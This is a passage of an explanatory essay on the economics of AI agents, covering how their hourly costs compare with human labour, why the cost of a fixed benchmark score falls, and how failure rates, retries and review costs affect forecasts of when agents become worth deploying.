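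Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. Ord calls the point where a model's curve touches the cheapest such line its sweet spot, because the model does the most human-equivalent work per dollar there. Further along the curve, he marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to 0.1 and a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

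At their most cost-efficient task lengths, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 an hour, for o3. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. Running a model near its limit costs much more. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its plateau begins, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rises from about $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for tasks less than three times as long.

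Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend. He cautions that the chart covers few models, that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and unusually expensive model. Since o3 and GPT-5 are among the models with the highest hourly costs, those estimates could account for much of the pattern.

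### A reply that counts successful runs

In March 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published an analysis on its blog that uses more of METR's data and reaches the opposite conclusion. The analysis multiplies the tokens used in each run by the model's price per token, then divides by what a person would have cost on the same task. For each model, it takes the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks close in length to the model's 50% horizon. The median is about 3% for current frontier models, and it shows no upward trend as horizons grow from minutes to hours.

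The analysis also limits spending directly. It estimates, for each length of task, the chance that a model succeeds and the chance that a successful run costs less than some fraction of the human cost:

p(success and affordable) = p(success) × p(affordable, given success)

The longest task for which this product is at least 50% is the affordable horizon. Whether the limit is a quarter of human cost, a thirty-second, or absent altogether, the horizon doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months, which is 12-fold to 16-fold growth a year. If the METR trend came mainly from rising spending relative to wages, the strictest limit should have slowed it a good deal. (The strictest limits do exclude some models, so fewer points support those trends.)

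This limit rises with the length of the task, unlike the price caps on GPQA Diamond. If human labor costs $120 an hour, a limit of 1/32 of human cost allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour one. If the ratio stays at 3% while the horizon grows 12-fold a year, the dollar cost of a task at the horizon also grows 12-fold a year. Redwood Research's result is therefore compatible with steeply rising spending per task, and conflicts only with the claim that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people.

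According to the analysis, Ord's method is flawed because it divides the budget for one set of tasks by the length of another. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of all lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a larger budget lets a model finish an eight-hour task, the whole curve shifts, and the horizon might move from two hours to a little more. The budget per task must be large enough for the eight-hour task, but Ord divides it by the two-hour horizon. For GPT-5, successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, his method gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful runs near the horizon.

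The objection seems right about the typical bill, because a budget is the most a run may cost and most runs stop well short of it. The variation from 9 to 64 also matters, because an error that differs so much between models could create or hide a trend. Ord's figures are still informative about the last part of each curve, where a buyer must authorise much more spending for a slightly longer horizon.

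The main weakness of the reply is that it counts successes. At any given length, models probably succeed on the tasks that happen to be cheap for them, and they may spend far more on the ones they fail. Suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks that would each cost $120 with a human. It succeeds on five at $3.60 each, or 3% of the human cost, and fails on the other five after spending $30 on each. The total is $168 for five results, or $33.60 per success, which is 28% of the human cost. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of finding out which results are correct.)

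Redwood Research's analysis includes two checks on whether failed runs hide an upward trend in the ratio. Counting failed runs raises the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily even when they fail, but changes little for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where failures are much rarer, the ratio still shows no upward trend and stays below 1, though that is a much weaker result than 3%. The checks make it unlikely that failures hide a strong upward trend, but they leave the true level of cost uncertain. The cost estimates are also rough, because METR's data usually give only a total token count, so the analysis assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens, and because the software that runs the agents differs between models.

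The reply has better evidence on the trend because it uses more and newer models, and costs for individual runs. Ord commented on a draft but does not seem to have published an answer. METR has since tested newer models, but extending either analysis may not be easy. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

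### Longer tasks or more effort

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) would count progress as coming from higher spending only if agents use more compute as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. An agent that does an eight-hour task for eight times the cost of a one-hour task spends more in total but the same amount per unit of work.

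He expects an agent's horizon to grow in proportion to its budget at first, as a person's does, and then to level off. A better model extends the proportional part to longer tasks. On a chart with cost as a fraction of human cost on the horizontal axis, this improvement is an almost vertical move upward, and it could happen again next year without making agents less competitive. If a gain came instead from raising spending from 3% to 30% of the human cost, repeating it with another tenfold increase would make the agent three times as expensive as the person.

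Greenblatt illustrates this with invented data and says it is his guess about 2025, though the flat ratio in METR's data supports it. He also thinks there were exceptions, and suggests that the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably used much more computation relative to human cost.

The distinction also explains why the GPQA Diamond and METR results can both be right. A GPQA question would take a person about as long in 2025 as in 2024, so a tenfold increase in the cost of running the exam is also a tenfold increase relative to human cost. Agents have cost more to run on METR's tasks because they finish bigger jobs. A forecaster who finds that half of progress on an exam comes from spending, and assumes the same for agents, would underestimate how fast affordable progress is.

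### How long a high cost lasts

Even if record results are expensive at first, they may soon become cheaper to match. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI notes that every model in his METR analysis was among the best available at its release, so the analysis can't show how much cheaper it later became to reach the same time horizon. Epoch AI imagines that the first agent able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If costs fall 10× a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000.

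The reply also concerns a broader argument of Ord's. According to Epoch AI, he argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by helping them make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for the gain every time they run the model. He compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1 on the AIME. Using 100 times more computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more computation for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the training curve is about half as steep, matching the larger gain through training alone would take 10,000 times more computation.

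Epoch AI largely accepts that longer outputs account for much of the gain, but it does not accept the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has only a few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better training methods can also make the slope steeper. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Ord had already allowed for falling prices when he wrote that users would have to wait for expensive capabilities to become affordable, so the disagreement is partly about how long they wait. His highest figure, $350 an hour for o3, is 2.9 times the human cost of $120. If prices fall 5× to 10× a year, o3 would match the human cost in six to eight months and reach a tenth of it in a year and a half to two years. At the 13× a year that Roodman estimates, both waits would be shorter.

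The delay before a new capability becomes affordable grows if hourly cost at the frontier is rising. If this cost grows by a factor m each year, and the cost of any capability falls by a factor r each year after it first appears, the delay grows by ln m/ln r years each year. With m = 3 and r = 10, it grows by nearly six months a year, so affordable capability advances about two-thirds as fast as the record. With m = 1, which is roughly what the flat ratio in METR's data implies if wages stay constant, the delay doesn't grow.

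## What makes a fixed score cheaper

The faster the cost of a fixed score falls, the sooner buyers can afford a new capability. The recent rate of decline can continue only as long as its causes do. Some causes, such as better chips, can recur for many years, but others, such as a seller giving up its profit margin, can happen only once.

The price of an answer is the product of four quantities:

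price per answer = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × (price ÷ cost)

Savings from fewer tokens, fewer operations per token and a lower cost per operation multiply. Suppose a new model needs half the tokens and a third of the operations per token, and runs on hardware that performs each operation for 30% less. If the seller's markup stays the same, its answers cost about 12% as much as before.

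### How each part shrinks

Models use fewer tokens when developers train them to reason more briefly. Epoch AI cites Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Much of the remaining waste comes from questions that models get wrong. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora et al., 2025) tested 19 open-weight models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Almost all of them used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. A model that stopped early on questions it could not answer would keep its score and cost less to run.

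Operations per token depend mostly on the active parameters, the trained numbers that a model uses for each token. Each takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Developers can reduce the number of active parameters by training a smaller model for longer or by distilling a large model into a small one. They can also use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few. Mixtral 8x7B uses two of its eight experts at a time, and the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128. Mixture-of-experts models led the frontier in tests by Prucs and colleagues, particularly on the harder benchmarks.

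These savings can partly cancel out. In the same tests, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters sometimes matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning at much greater length. The smaller models still used less computation overall, but they saved less than their size suggests. Longer text also takes more computation per token, because a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This comparison accounts for about 2% of the operations in a text of 512 tokens and more than half in one of 32,000.

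The cost per operation depends on the chip and on how busy the software keeps it. A host can keep a chip busier by processing many users' questions in one batch. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when cloud chips handled 64 questions at once instead of one. Storing parameters in fewer bits also helps, and each step down in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. In another method, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once.

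Buyers can also save by sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80 million questions, divided between four small models on Apple computers and a large one in the cloud. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut costs by 59% compared with sending everything to the large model, and a perfect router would have cut them by 74%.

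### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Outsiders have to infer most of these causes from prices. Gundlach and colleagues start with how fast open-weight models get cheaper. Those models' prices should stay close to cost, so their fall should reflect technical progress. They divide the rate for closed models by this rate to get the effect of competition. They then divide the open-weight rate by the rate of hardware improvement to get algorithmic progress, which here covers everything from better training data to distillation.

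The table applies these steps to the paper's results. The paper's tables don't list closed models separately, so the competition column compares all models with open-weight ones.

| Sample | Total annual reduction | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto models | 5.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| AIME, Pareto models | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |
| GPQA Diamond, every model | 3.8× | 3.1× | 1.4× | 0.85× |
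| AIME, every model | 7.0× | 2.6× | 1.4× | 1.9× |

The headline estimate of about 3× a year for algorithms comes from the first two rows. Their 90% intervals are 1.5× to 6.8× and 1.4× to 7.9×, which don't include any uncertainty in the hardware rate.

In the third row, which covers all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, and the interval (0.6× to 2.4×) includes 1×, meaning no change. After the hardware adjustment, the factor is 0.85×, which would mean that algorithms made a given score about 18% more expensive each year.

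The argument about open-weight prices gives no reason to prefer either sample, since competition that holds a good model's price close to cost would do the same for a poor one. The cost of a fixed score depends on the best models available, which the Pareto sample describes, while the full sample describes the average open-weight model. The full sample's 1.2× is also probably too low. Scatter biases this regression towards slow rates, as explained earlier, and the full sample has more scatter. Score and date explain 52% of its variation in cost, compared with 73% among Pareto models. But the Pareto filter biases the rate upwards. A rate of 3× is a reasonable central estimate for the best open-weight models, though the evidence is weaker than the close match between the first two rows suggests.

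### Does the gap between closed and open models measure competition?

A model's price per token, and therefore its margin, is the same whether the questions are about chemistry or algebra, so falling margins should affect both benchmarks about equally. Among Pareto models, however, the competition factor is 1.2× on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× on AIME. The two sets of Pareto models aren't identical, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

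The larger factors also imply very high initial margins. A factor of 2.5× a year compounds to 4.2× over the 19 months of data. Even if sellers had cut their prices to cost by November 2025, they would have had to start at more than four times cost, a gross margin of 76%. The 3.1× in the third row would require a starting price of six times cost.

Part of the gap is probably due to differences in the scores the models reach. In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the GPQA Diamond frontier, while closed models made up the top. Costs fall faster at high scores, so closed models would show a faster decline even if profit margins stayed constant. Closed developers may also have made faster technical progress, especially in mathematics. The best evidence for competition is that open-weight models don't show the sudden price drop in the 40% to 60% band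 of GPQA Diamond.

Open-weight prices don't track cost perfectly either. A host that gains customers can fill larger batches, which makes each answer cheaper to produce without any new algorithm. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these economies of scale but expected them to have little effect on the cheap hosts in their data. They also agreed with a reader that many hosts set their prices for fast service, and they use the lowest available price to limit this problem.

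### Which hardware rate to use

The hardware factor of 1.4× is 1/0.7, because Gundlach and colleagues take Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, to mean that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls 30% a year. Taken literally, the title gives a factor of 1.3×, or a 23% fall in cost a year.

The paper's reading is probably right, because Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) also describes hardware costs as "dropping 30% per year". Using a factor of 1.3 instead would raise the estimate for algorithms only slightly, from 3.2× to 3.5× on GPQA Diamond and from 3.3× to 3.6× on AIME.

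The period matters more. According to newer data from Epoch AI, the computing performance that a dollar of chip spending buys grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The benchmark prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, mostly within the period of faster growth. A hardware factor of 2 would leave 2.3× for algorithms on both benchmarks, but that correction is probably too large because hosts also use chips they bought in earlier years.

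The categories are also hard to separate. Chip prices include the chipmaker's margin, so a price cut caused by stronger competition among chipmakers would count as better hardware. Epoch AI weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Dividing by this measure would count savings from lower precision as algorithmic progress, even though they partly depend on chips that support it.

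Pricing old and new models on the same day avoids the hardware adjustment, because every host then has access to current chips. The earlier version of the analysis did this with prices from mid-2025 and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A regression on open-weight models gave a price decline of 3× to 4× a year. Following only the record-low prices within each score band gave 7× to 28×, with a geometric mean of 11.8×. These prices are per token, not per answer. Input token prices fell almost twice as fast as output token prices, so users of long reasoning gained less.

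### Energy and operations per answer

Energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on prices. For each year from 2023 to 2025, Saad-Falcon and colleagues paired the best model that could run on a local machine with a leading chip for such machines, and tested the pairs on chat and reasoning questions. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3× over the period, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to hardware. Gundlach and colleagues compare the 3.1× with their own estimate of 3×, but theirs is an annual rate, while the 3.1× covers two years and is equivalent to 1.8× a year.

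The models' 3.1× share is just the rise in the success rate from 23.2% to 71.3%, not a fall in energy at a fixed score. The remaining 1.7× matches a fall in average power from about 293 to 171 watts.

Watts also measure the rate of energy use, not the total. A model that thinks ten times as long at the same power and accuracy has the same accuracy per watt but uses ten times the energy. Accuracy per joule, which accounts for total energy, rose 18× in two years, of which the study attributes 5.9× to hardware. At the rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), hardware efficiency would rise only about 2× in that time. The study's figure is probably higher because the chip chosen for 2023, Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000, was already old. Its data sheet dates from March 2019, while Apple's M4 Max, the chip for 2025, came out in 2024. Five years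 of 40% gains multiply to 5.4×.

Prucs and colleagues measure computation more directly, using the model's design and the length of its text to estimate the number of operations per answer. Their efficiency score, which is average accuracy divided by the base-10 logarithm of the average number of operations, generally rose from mid-2023 to mid-2025.

This doesn't give an annual reduction factor, and the efficiency score barely changes when a model uses fewer operations. A hypothetical model that gets 60% with 10^15 operations per answer has an efficiency score of 0.60/15, or 0.040. Cutting its operations tenfold raises the score to 0.60/14, or 0.043. Raising accuracy to 64.3% with the original number of operations would do the same. The upward trend could therefore come almost entirely from better answers. Neither the energy study nor the operations study can confirm or refute a 3× annual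 fall in the cost of a fixed score.

### Catching up and setting records

Research on algorithmic progress is more often about training models than running them, and it uses the term for two things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a result someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give a developer trying to set a new record with a given amount of computation. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because the follower knows the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs, and because the leader may have used far more computation than necessary.

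Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate progress among models at the frontier. They use results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, where the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assume that

C = k·ln F + q

Here C is capability, F is the computation used in training, and q is the quality of the methods. The slope k is how much capability rises when training computation is multiplied by e. The average k is 0.168 across three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among record-setting models, q rises by 0.297 a year. The training computation needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

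This is the same kind of conversion as e^(g/b) earlier, and it is just as sensitive to the slope. The Llama 2 family (k = 0.20) gives 4×, while Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) gives 20×. Across the three families, the estimates and their intervals run from 1× to 50×. Following the models with the best methods instead of the highest capability gives a central estimate of 9×. These figures exclude models known to be distilled, but including them gives a similar result of about 5×.

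The same equation implies that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training computation were held constant, a little over half of the record's actual rise of 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues also tried to measure catch-up directly by tracking the models that reached a given capability with less training computation than any earlier model. Their estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they consider the method quite unreliable. They give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Treating that as a monthly rate would imply a 5^12-fold reduction in a year, or more than 200 million times.

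An informal analysis from the end of 2025 uses a similar direct method and also measures training computation rather than running cost. Its weighted average over several score thresholds puts catch-up at about 60× a year. The median is 16×, and the individual thresholds range from 2× to about 30,000×. Its final estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

A critic objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable, and that the trends start from wasteful models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Removing those two lowered the average only to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. It is harder to dismiss the objections that newer models may have trained more heavily for the benchmarks, and that many reason at length, which replaces some training computation with a higher running cost. The two sides made similar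 forecasts for the following year, 20× and about 13×.

Even a 60× fall in training computation could accompany a much slower fall in running costs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model's size, and so its operations per token, grows with the square root of its training computation. By this rule, a 6× fall in training computation makes each token 2.4× cheaper to generate, a 9× fall makes it 3× cheaper, and a 60× fall makes it 7.7× cheaper. The result for a 9× fall matches the 3× for algorithms, although the rule ignores changes in the number of tokens. The rule also fails when developers train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run.

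Catch-up can also be measured, without using prices or training data, by how long frontier performance takes to reach consumer hardware. Epoch AI reports that this happens within a year. Since a home graphics card limits the size of the model it can run, this suggests that much of catch-up comes from fitting the same ability into smaller models.

### How long the causes can last

Falling margins are the most limited cause. Gundlach and colleagues note that they stop producing savings once prices reach the competitive level. Prices can rise when a cheap host stops offering an old model, which happened several times in their later data. They excluded those increases because they don't reflect technical progress.

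Shorter reasoning has a limit too, and models may be close to it on some exams. GPT-5.6 Luna's price of $0.0004 per GPQA Diamond question covers at most 67 output tokens. If reading a question takes 200 tokens, that alone costs $0.0002, so even a one-token answer would only about halve the price. Lower precision is also limited, because developers who start from four bits per parameter can halve that number only twice more before they reach one bit.

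Smaller models may be a more lasting source of savings, but they probably have a minimum useful size. Epoch AI suggests that very small models can't do general work as agents, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each expert in a mixture-of-experts model needs a certain size to be useful. In their data, ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, are the most cost-efficient at the lowest scores, while mixture-of-experts models are the most cost-efficient at higher scores. This pattern is only suggestive, since the mixture-of-experts models are often newer and may be better for other reasons. Distillation is also limited because it needs a stronger model to imitate. If the best models stopped improving, small models could keep catching up for a while, but would eventually have little left to learn from them.

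Hardware can keep improving after these savings run out, but it improves in bursts, and buyers don't always benefit immediately. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which helps chipmakers keep prices high.

Hardware may soon be the main reason that old scores keep getting cheaper to reach. In the lowest GPQA Diamond band, cost fell only 1.7× a year, of which hardware accounts for about 1.4×. A low ceiling effect could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that savings from other sources have run out. But if only the hardware savings continued, at 1.4× a year, a tenfold fall in cost would take about six and a half years, whereas at 5.3× a year it would take less than a year and a half.

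## Forecasting deployment

A company will hand a job to AI once AI does it well enough for less than the alternative, which is usually a person's pay. If a model can already do the job but costs too much, the annual reduction factor sets the date. Let C be today's AI cost, H the human cost and r the annual reduction factor. After t years the AI cost is C/r^t, which equals H when

t = ln(C/H) / ln(r)

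### Waiting for the price to fall

Epoch AI's imagined agent, which rebuilds the web interface of an economic model for $50,000, can serve as an example. Suppose that a freelancer would do the job for $2,000 (an invented figure). The AI cost must then fall 25-fold:

| Annual reduction factor | Years until AI is cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| 10× | 1.4 |
| 5× | 2.0 |
| 3× | 2.9 |
| 1.4× (better hardware only) | 9.6 |

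An error in r matters more here than an error in either cost. If the freelancer would actually charge $1,000, the wait at 10× a year grows by less than four months, but if the true rate is 3× a year, the wait grows by a year and a half. For a job that has just become possible, and only with the most expensive models, the cost could plausibly fall 30× in the first year, which would make the wait about 11 months.

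The formula predicts when AI will become cheaper, but most companies may switch much later. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change too.

The formula also assumes that some model can do the job. A fuller forecast takes the date when a model first does the job well enough and adds t if t is positive. Falling cost therefore affects the date only if AI costs more than the alternative when it first becomes good enough. This was true of o3 at the limit of its ability, where Ord put its hourly cost at about three times an engineer's. But in METR's later data, successful runs near a model's 50% time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would. At that price t is negative, so the forecast depends only on when a model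 becomes good enough.

A model that succeeds half the time is not good enough for most purposes, and failed attempts also cost money. The argument that capability limits deployment before cost does depends on how often agents fail as tasks get longer.

### Longer tasks and failed attempts

In May 2025, Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of these failures. A task is a chain of steps, the agent must get every step right, and each minute of work (measured in human time) carries the same risk of a fatal error. The success rate then halves with every h hours of task length:

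p = 2^(−T/h)

Here T is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

To turn this into a cost model, suppose that the AI costs c for each hour of human work it replaces, while a person costs w. If the buyer reruns every failed attempt from the start, a success takes 2^(T/h) attempts on average. The AI costs c·T·2^(T/h) per success and the person costs w·T, so the AI is cheaper up to

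T = h·log₂(w/c)

At a cost ratio c/w of 3%, the limit is 5.1 times h, so an agent with a four-hour horizon would be worth using on tasks of up to 20 hours. A tenfold price cut raises the limit to 8.4 times h, or 34 hours, while doubling h instead raises it to 40 hours. Each further tenfold price cut adds another 3.3 times h, but each further doubling of h doubles the limit.

This comparison favours capability only because the AI is already cheap. When the AI costs a tenth as much per hour as a person, a tenfold price cut and a doubling of h raise the limit by the same amount. If the AI costs 80% as much, the limit is 0.32 times h. A tenfold price cut then raises it to 3.6 times h, while doubling h raises it to 0.64 times the old h.

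The two also improve at different speeds. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, horizons have been growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. If the cost ratio starts at 3%, a year of growth at that pace multiplies the limit by 10, while a tenfold fall in price over the same year multiplies it by 1.7.

### If the failure rate falls during a task

The constant failure rate is doubtful, and Ord no longer defends it. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change as a task goes on. With h still the 50% horizon, the success rate is

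p = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's original model. When κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put κ at around 0.6 for most agents.

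The longest task on which AI is cheaper becomes

T = h·(log₂(w/c))^(1/κ)

With κ at 0.6 and a 3% cost ratio, the limit is 15 times h instead of 5. A tenfold price cut raises it to 35 times h, while doubling h raises it to only 30 times the original h. The price cut is worth more than the doubling whenever κ is below about 0.73, a value well inside Hamilton's range. Over a year, though, the horizon still matters more, because tenfold growth in h multiplies the limit by ten for any κ, while a tenfold fall in price multiplies it by 2.3 when κ is 0.6.

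A lower κ raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, it is about 1/1,160. If all horizons grow 10× a year, tasks that agents complete half the time today would reach 99% reliability in 1.8 years under the constant rate and 3.1 years under the Weibull curve. In either case, a buyer who needs 99% reliability and can't check the work would wait longer for it than for a 25-fold price cut, which takes 1.4 years if prices fall 10× a year.

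The data don't show which curve is right. METR's S-shaped curve fits about as well as the Weibull, and each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves give similar horizons at middling success rates, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's.

The assumption about retries is probably a bigger problem. It gives a second attempt the same chance of success as the first, but some tasks may be too hard for a given agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks of some length and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, which implies two attempts per success under this assumption. The true average is 5.6, because the hard tasks take an average of ten attempts each. Ord noted in 2025 that such a mixture can also produce the falling failure rate, even if the rate is constant within every task. Hamilton likewise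 warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

A sensible buyer would pay a person to do the hard tasks. Cost-of-pass with a human fallback accounts for this by assigning each problem to the model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper, but Erol and colleagues leave out the cost of checking whether an answer is right. At the limits above, an agent succeeds once in 33 attempts on average, and someone has to identify the successful attempt.

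### The cost of checking

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, reports the cost of checking a model's work. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the win rate is how often they prefer the model's. On the 220 public tasks, the professional's work cost $361 on average and took almost seven hours, while reviewing a model's work cost $86 and took 109 minutes.

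Suppose that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

C + R + (1 − p)·H

where R is the cost of the review and p is the win rate. If the expert instead keeps rerunning the model until it wins, the expected cost is (C + R)/p. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how many times cheaper each approach is than an expert working alone:

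| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review and rework | One try, then the expert | Retry until it wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o is the cheapest model to run, but it is the only one that makes the work more expensive. Making GPT-5 free would save about 76 cents of the $307 that a task costs with one try, while raising its win rate by ten points would save $36. Even if a model were free and always won, the $86 review would remain, so the cost could fall at most 4.2-fold.

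*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top win rate on GDPval was 60% by February 2026, plus 14% ties. With the same review cost, and excluding the cost of running the model, trying the model once would be 1.6 times cheaper than using an expert, or 2.0 times if ties count as good enough. These figures are hard to update because OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026.

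The win rate is a strict standard. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A buyer who redid only that 29% would pay about $151 per task, which is 2.4 times cheaper than using the expert.

However, the calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all tasks. If reviewers missed all of these catastrophic failures, an average loss of roughly $3,000 each would cancel the saving from trying the model once.

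Review and failure can also go into the crossing-time formula. Trying the model pays only if C is less than p·H − R, so the wait is

t = ln(C/(p·H − R)) / ln(r)

In the earlier example, AI costs $50,000 for a job that a freelancer does for $2,000. If reviewing the AI's work costs 24% of the freelancer's fee, as on GDPval, and the AI's cost falls 10× a year, AI becomes worth trying after 1.6 years if it succeeds 90% of the time, 2.0 years at 50% and 2.6 years at 30%. If it succeeds less than 24% of the time, it is never worth trying, even if it is free. Some work was far from that threshold in February, when the best model produced acceptable work on 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work such as product animations. Clients had paid $600 per project on average, so even a free model would have been worth trying only if a client could review its work for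 less than $24.

The limit on task length changes too. The table adds a review costing 24% of the human cost to every attempt and gives the longest task on which AI is cheaper, as a multiple of today's h:

| Assumptions | At a 3% cost ratio | After a tenfold price cut | After h doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate, free checking | 5.1 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6), free checking | 14.9 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
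| Constant failure rate, paid review | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Falling failure rate, paid review | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

With paid review, the price of AI hardly matters and the shape of the failure curve matters much less. A review share of 24% is probably too high for software with good automatic tests, and the first two rows are closer to that case. The share may also fall for other kinds of work. Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewers to get faster with practice, but Brand and Burnham expect people to spend a growing share of their working time on checking as AI takes over carrying out tasks.

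### Comparing agents and people at the same budget

So far, each job has been either done or not done. In research and optimisation, more money usually buys a better result from both agents and people, so a comparison needs the whole curve for each. METR defines several measures of this kind. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches for x dollars and s_H(x) the score people reach for the same money:

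- **Human-relative cost at a fixed score** is what people would spend to reach that score, divided by what the agent spends. It is H/C in the crossing-time formula, and AI becomes cheaper when it passes 1.
- **The expenditure horizon** is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people.
- **Human-relative expenditure saving** is the most that a buyer can save by using the agent first and switching to people when its progress slows.

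Suppose that people speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500, and that an agent speeds it up by √(x/2,500) percent for x dollars. The agent's curve is invented. Both give the same speedup for $2,500, which is the expenditure horizon. The buyer should switch from the agent to people earlier, at $625, when the agent has sped up the program by 0.5%. People would have charged $1,250 for that speedup, so the buyer saves $625.

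METR (2026) measured the expenditure horizons of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, so even the best agent matched people only up to a speedup of about 1.2%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them.

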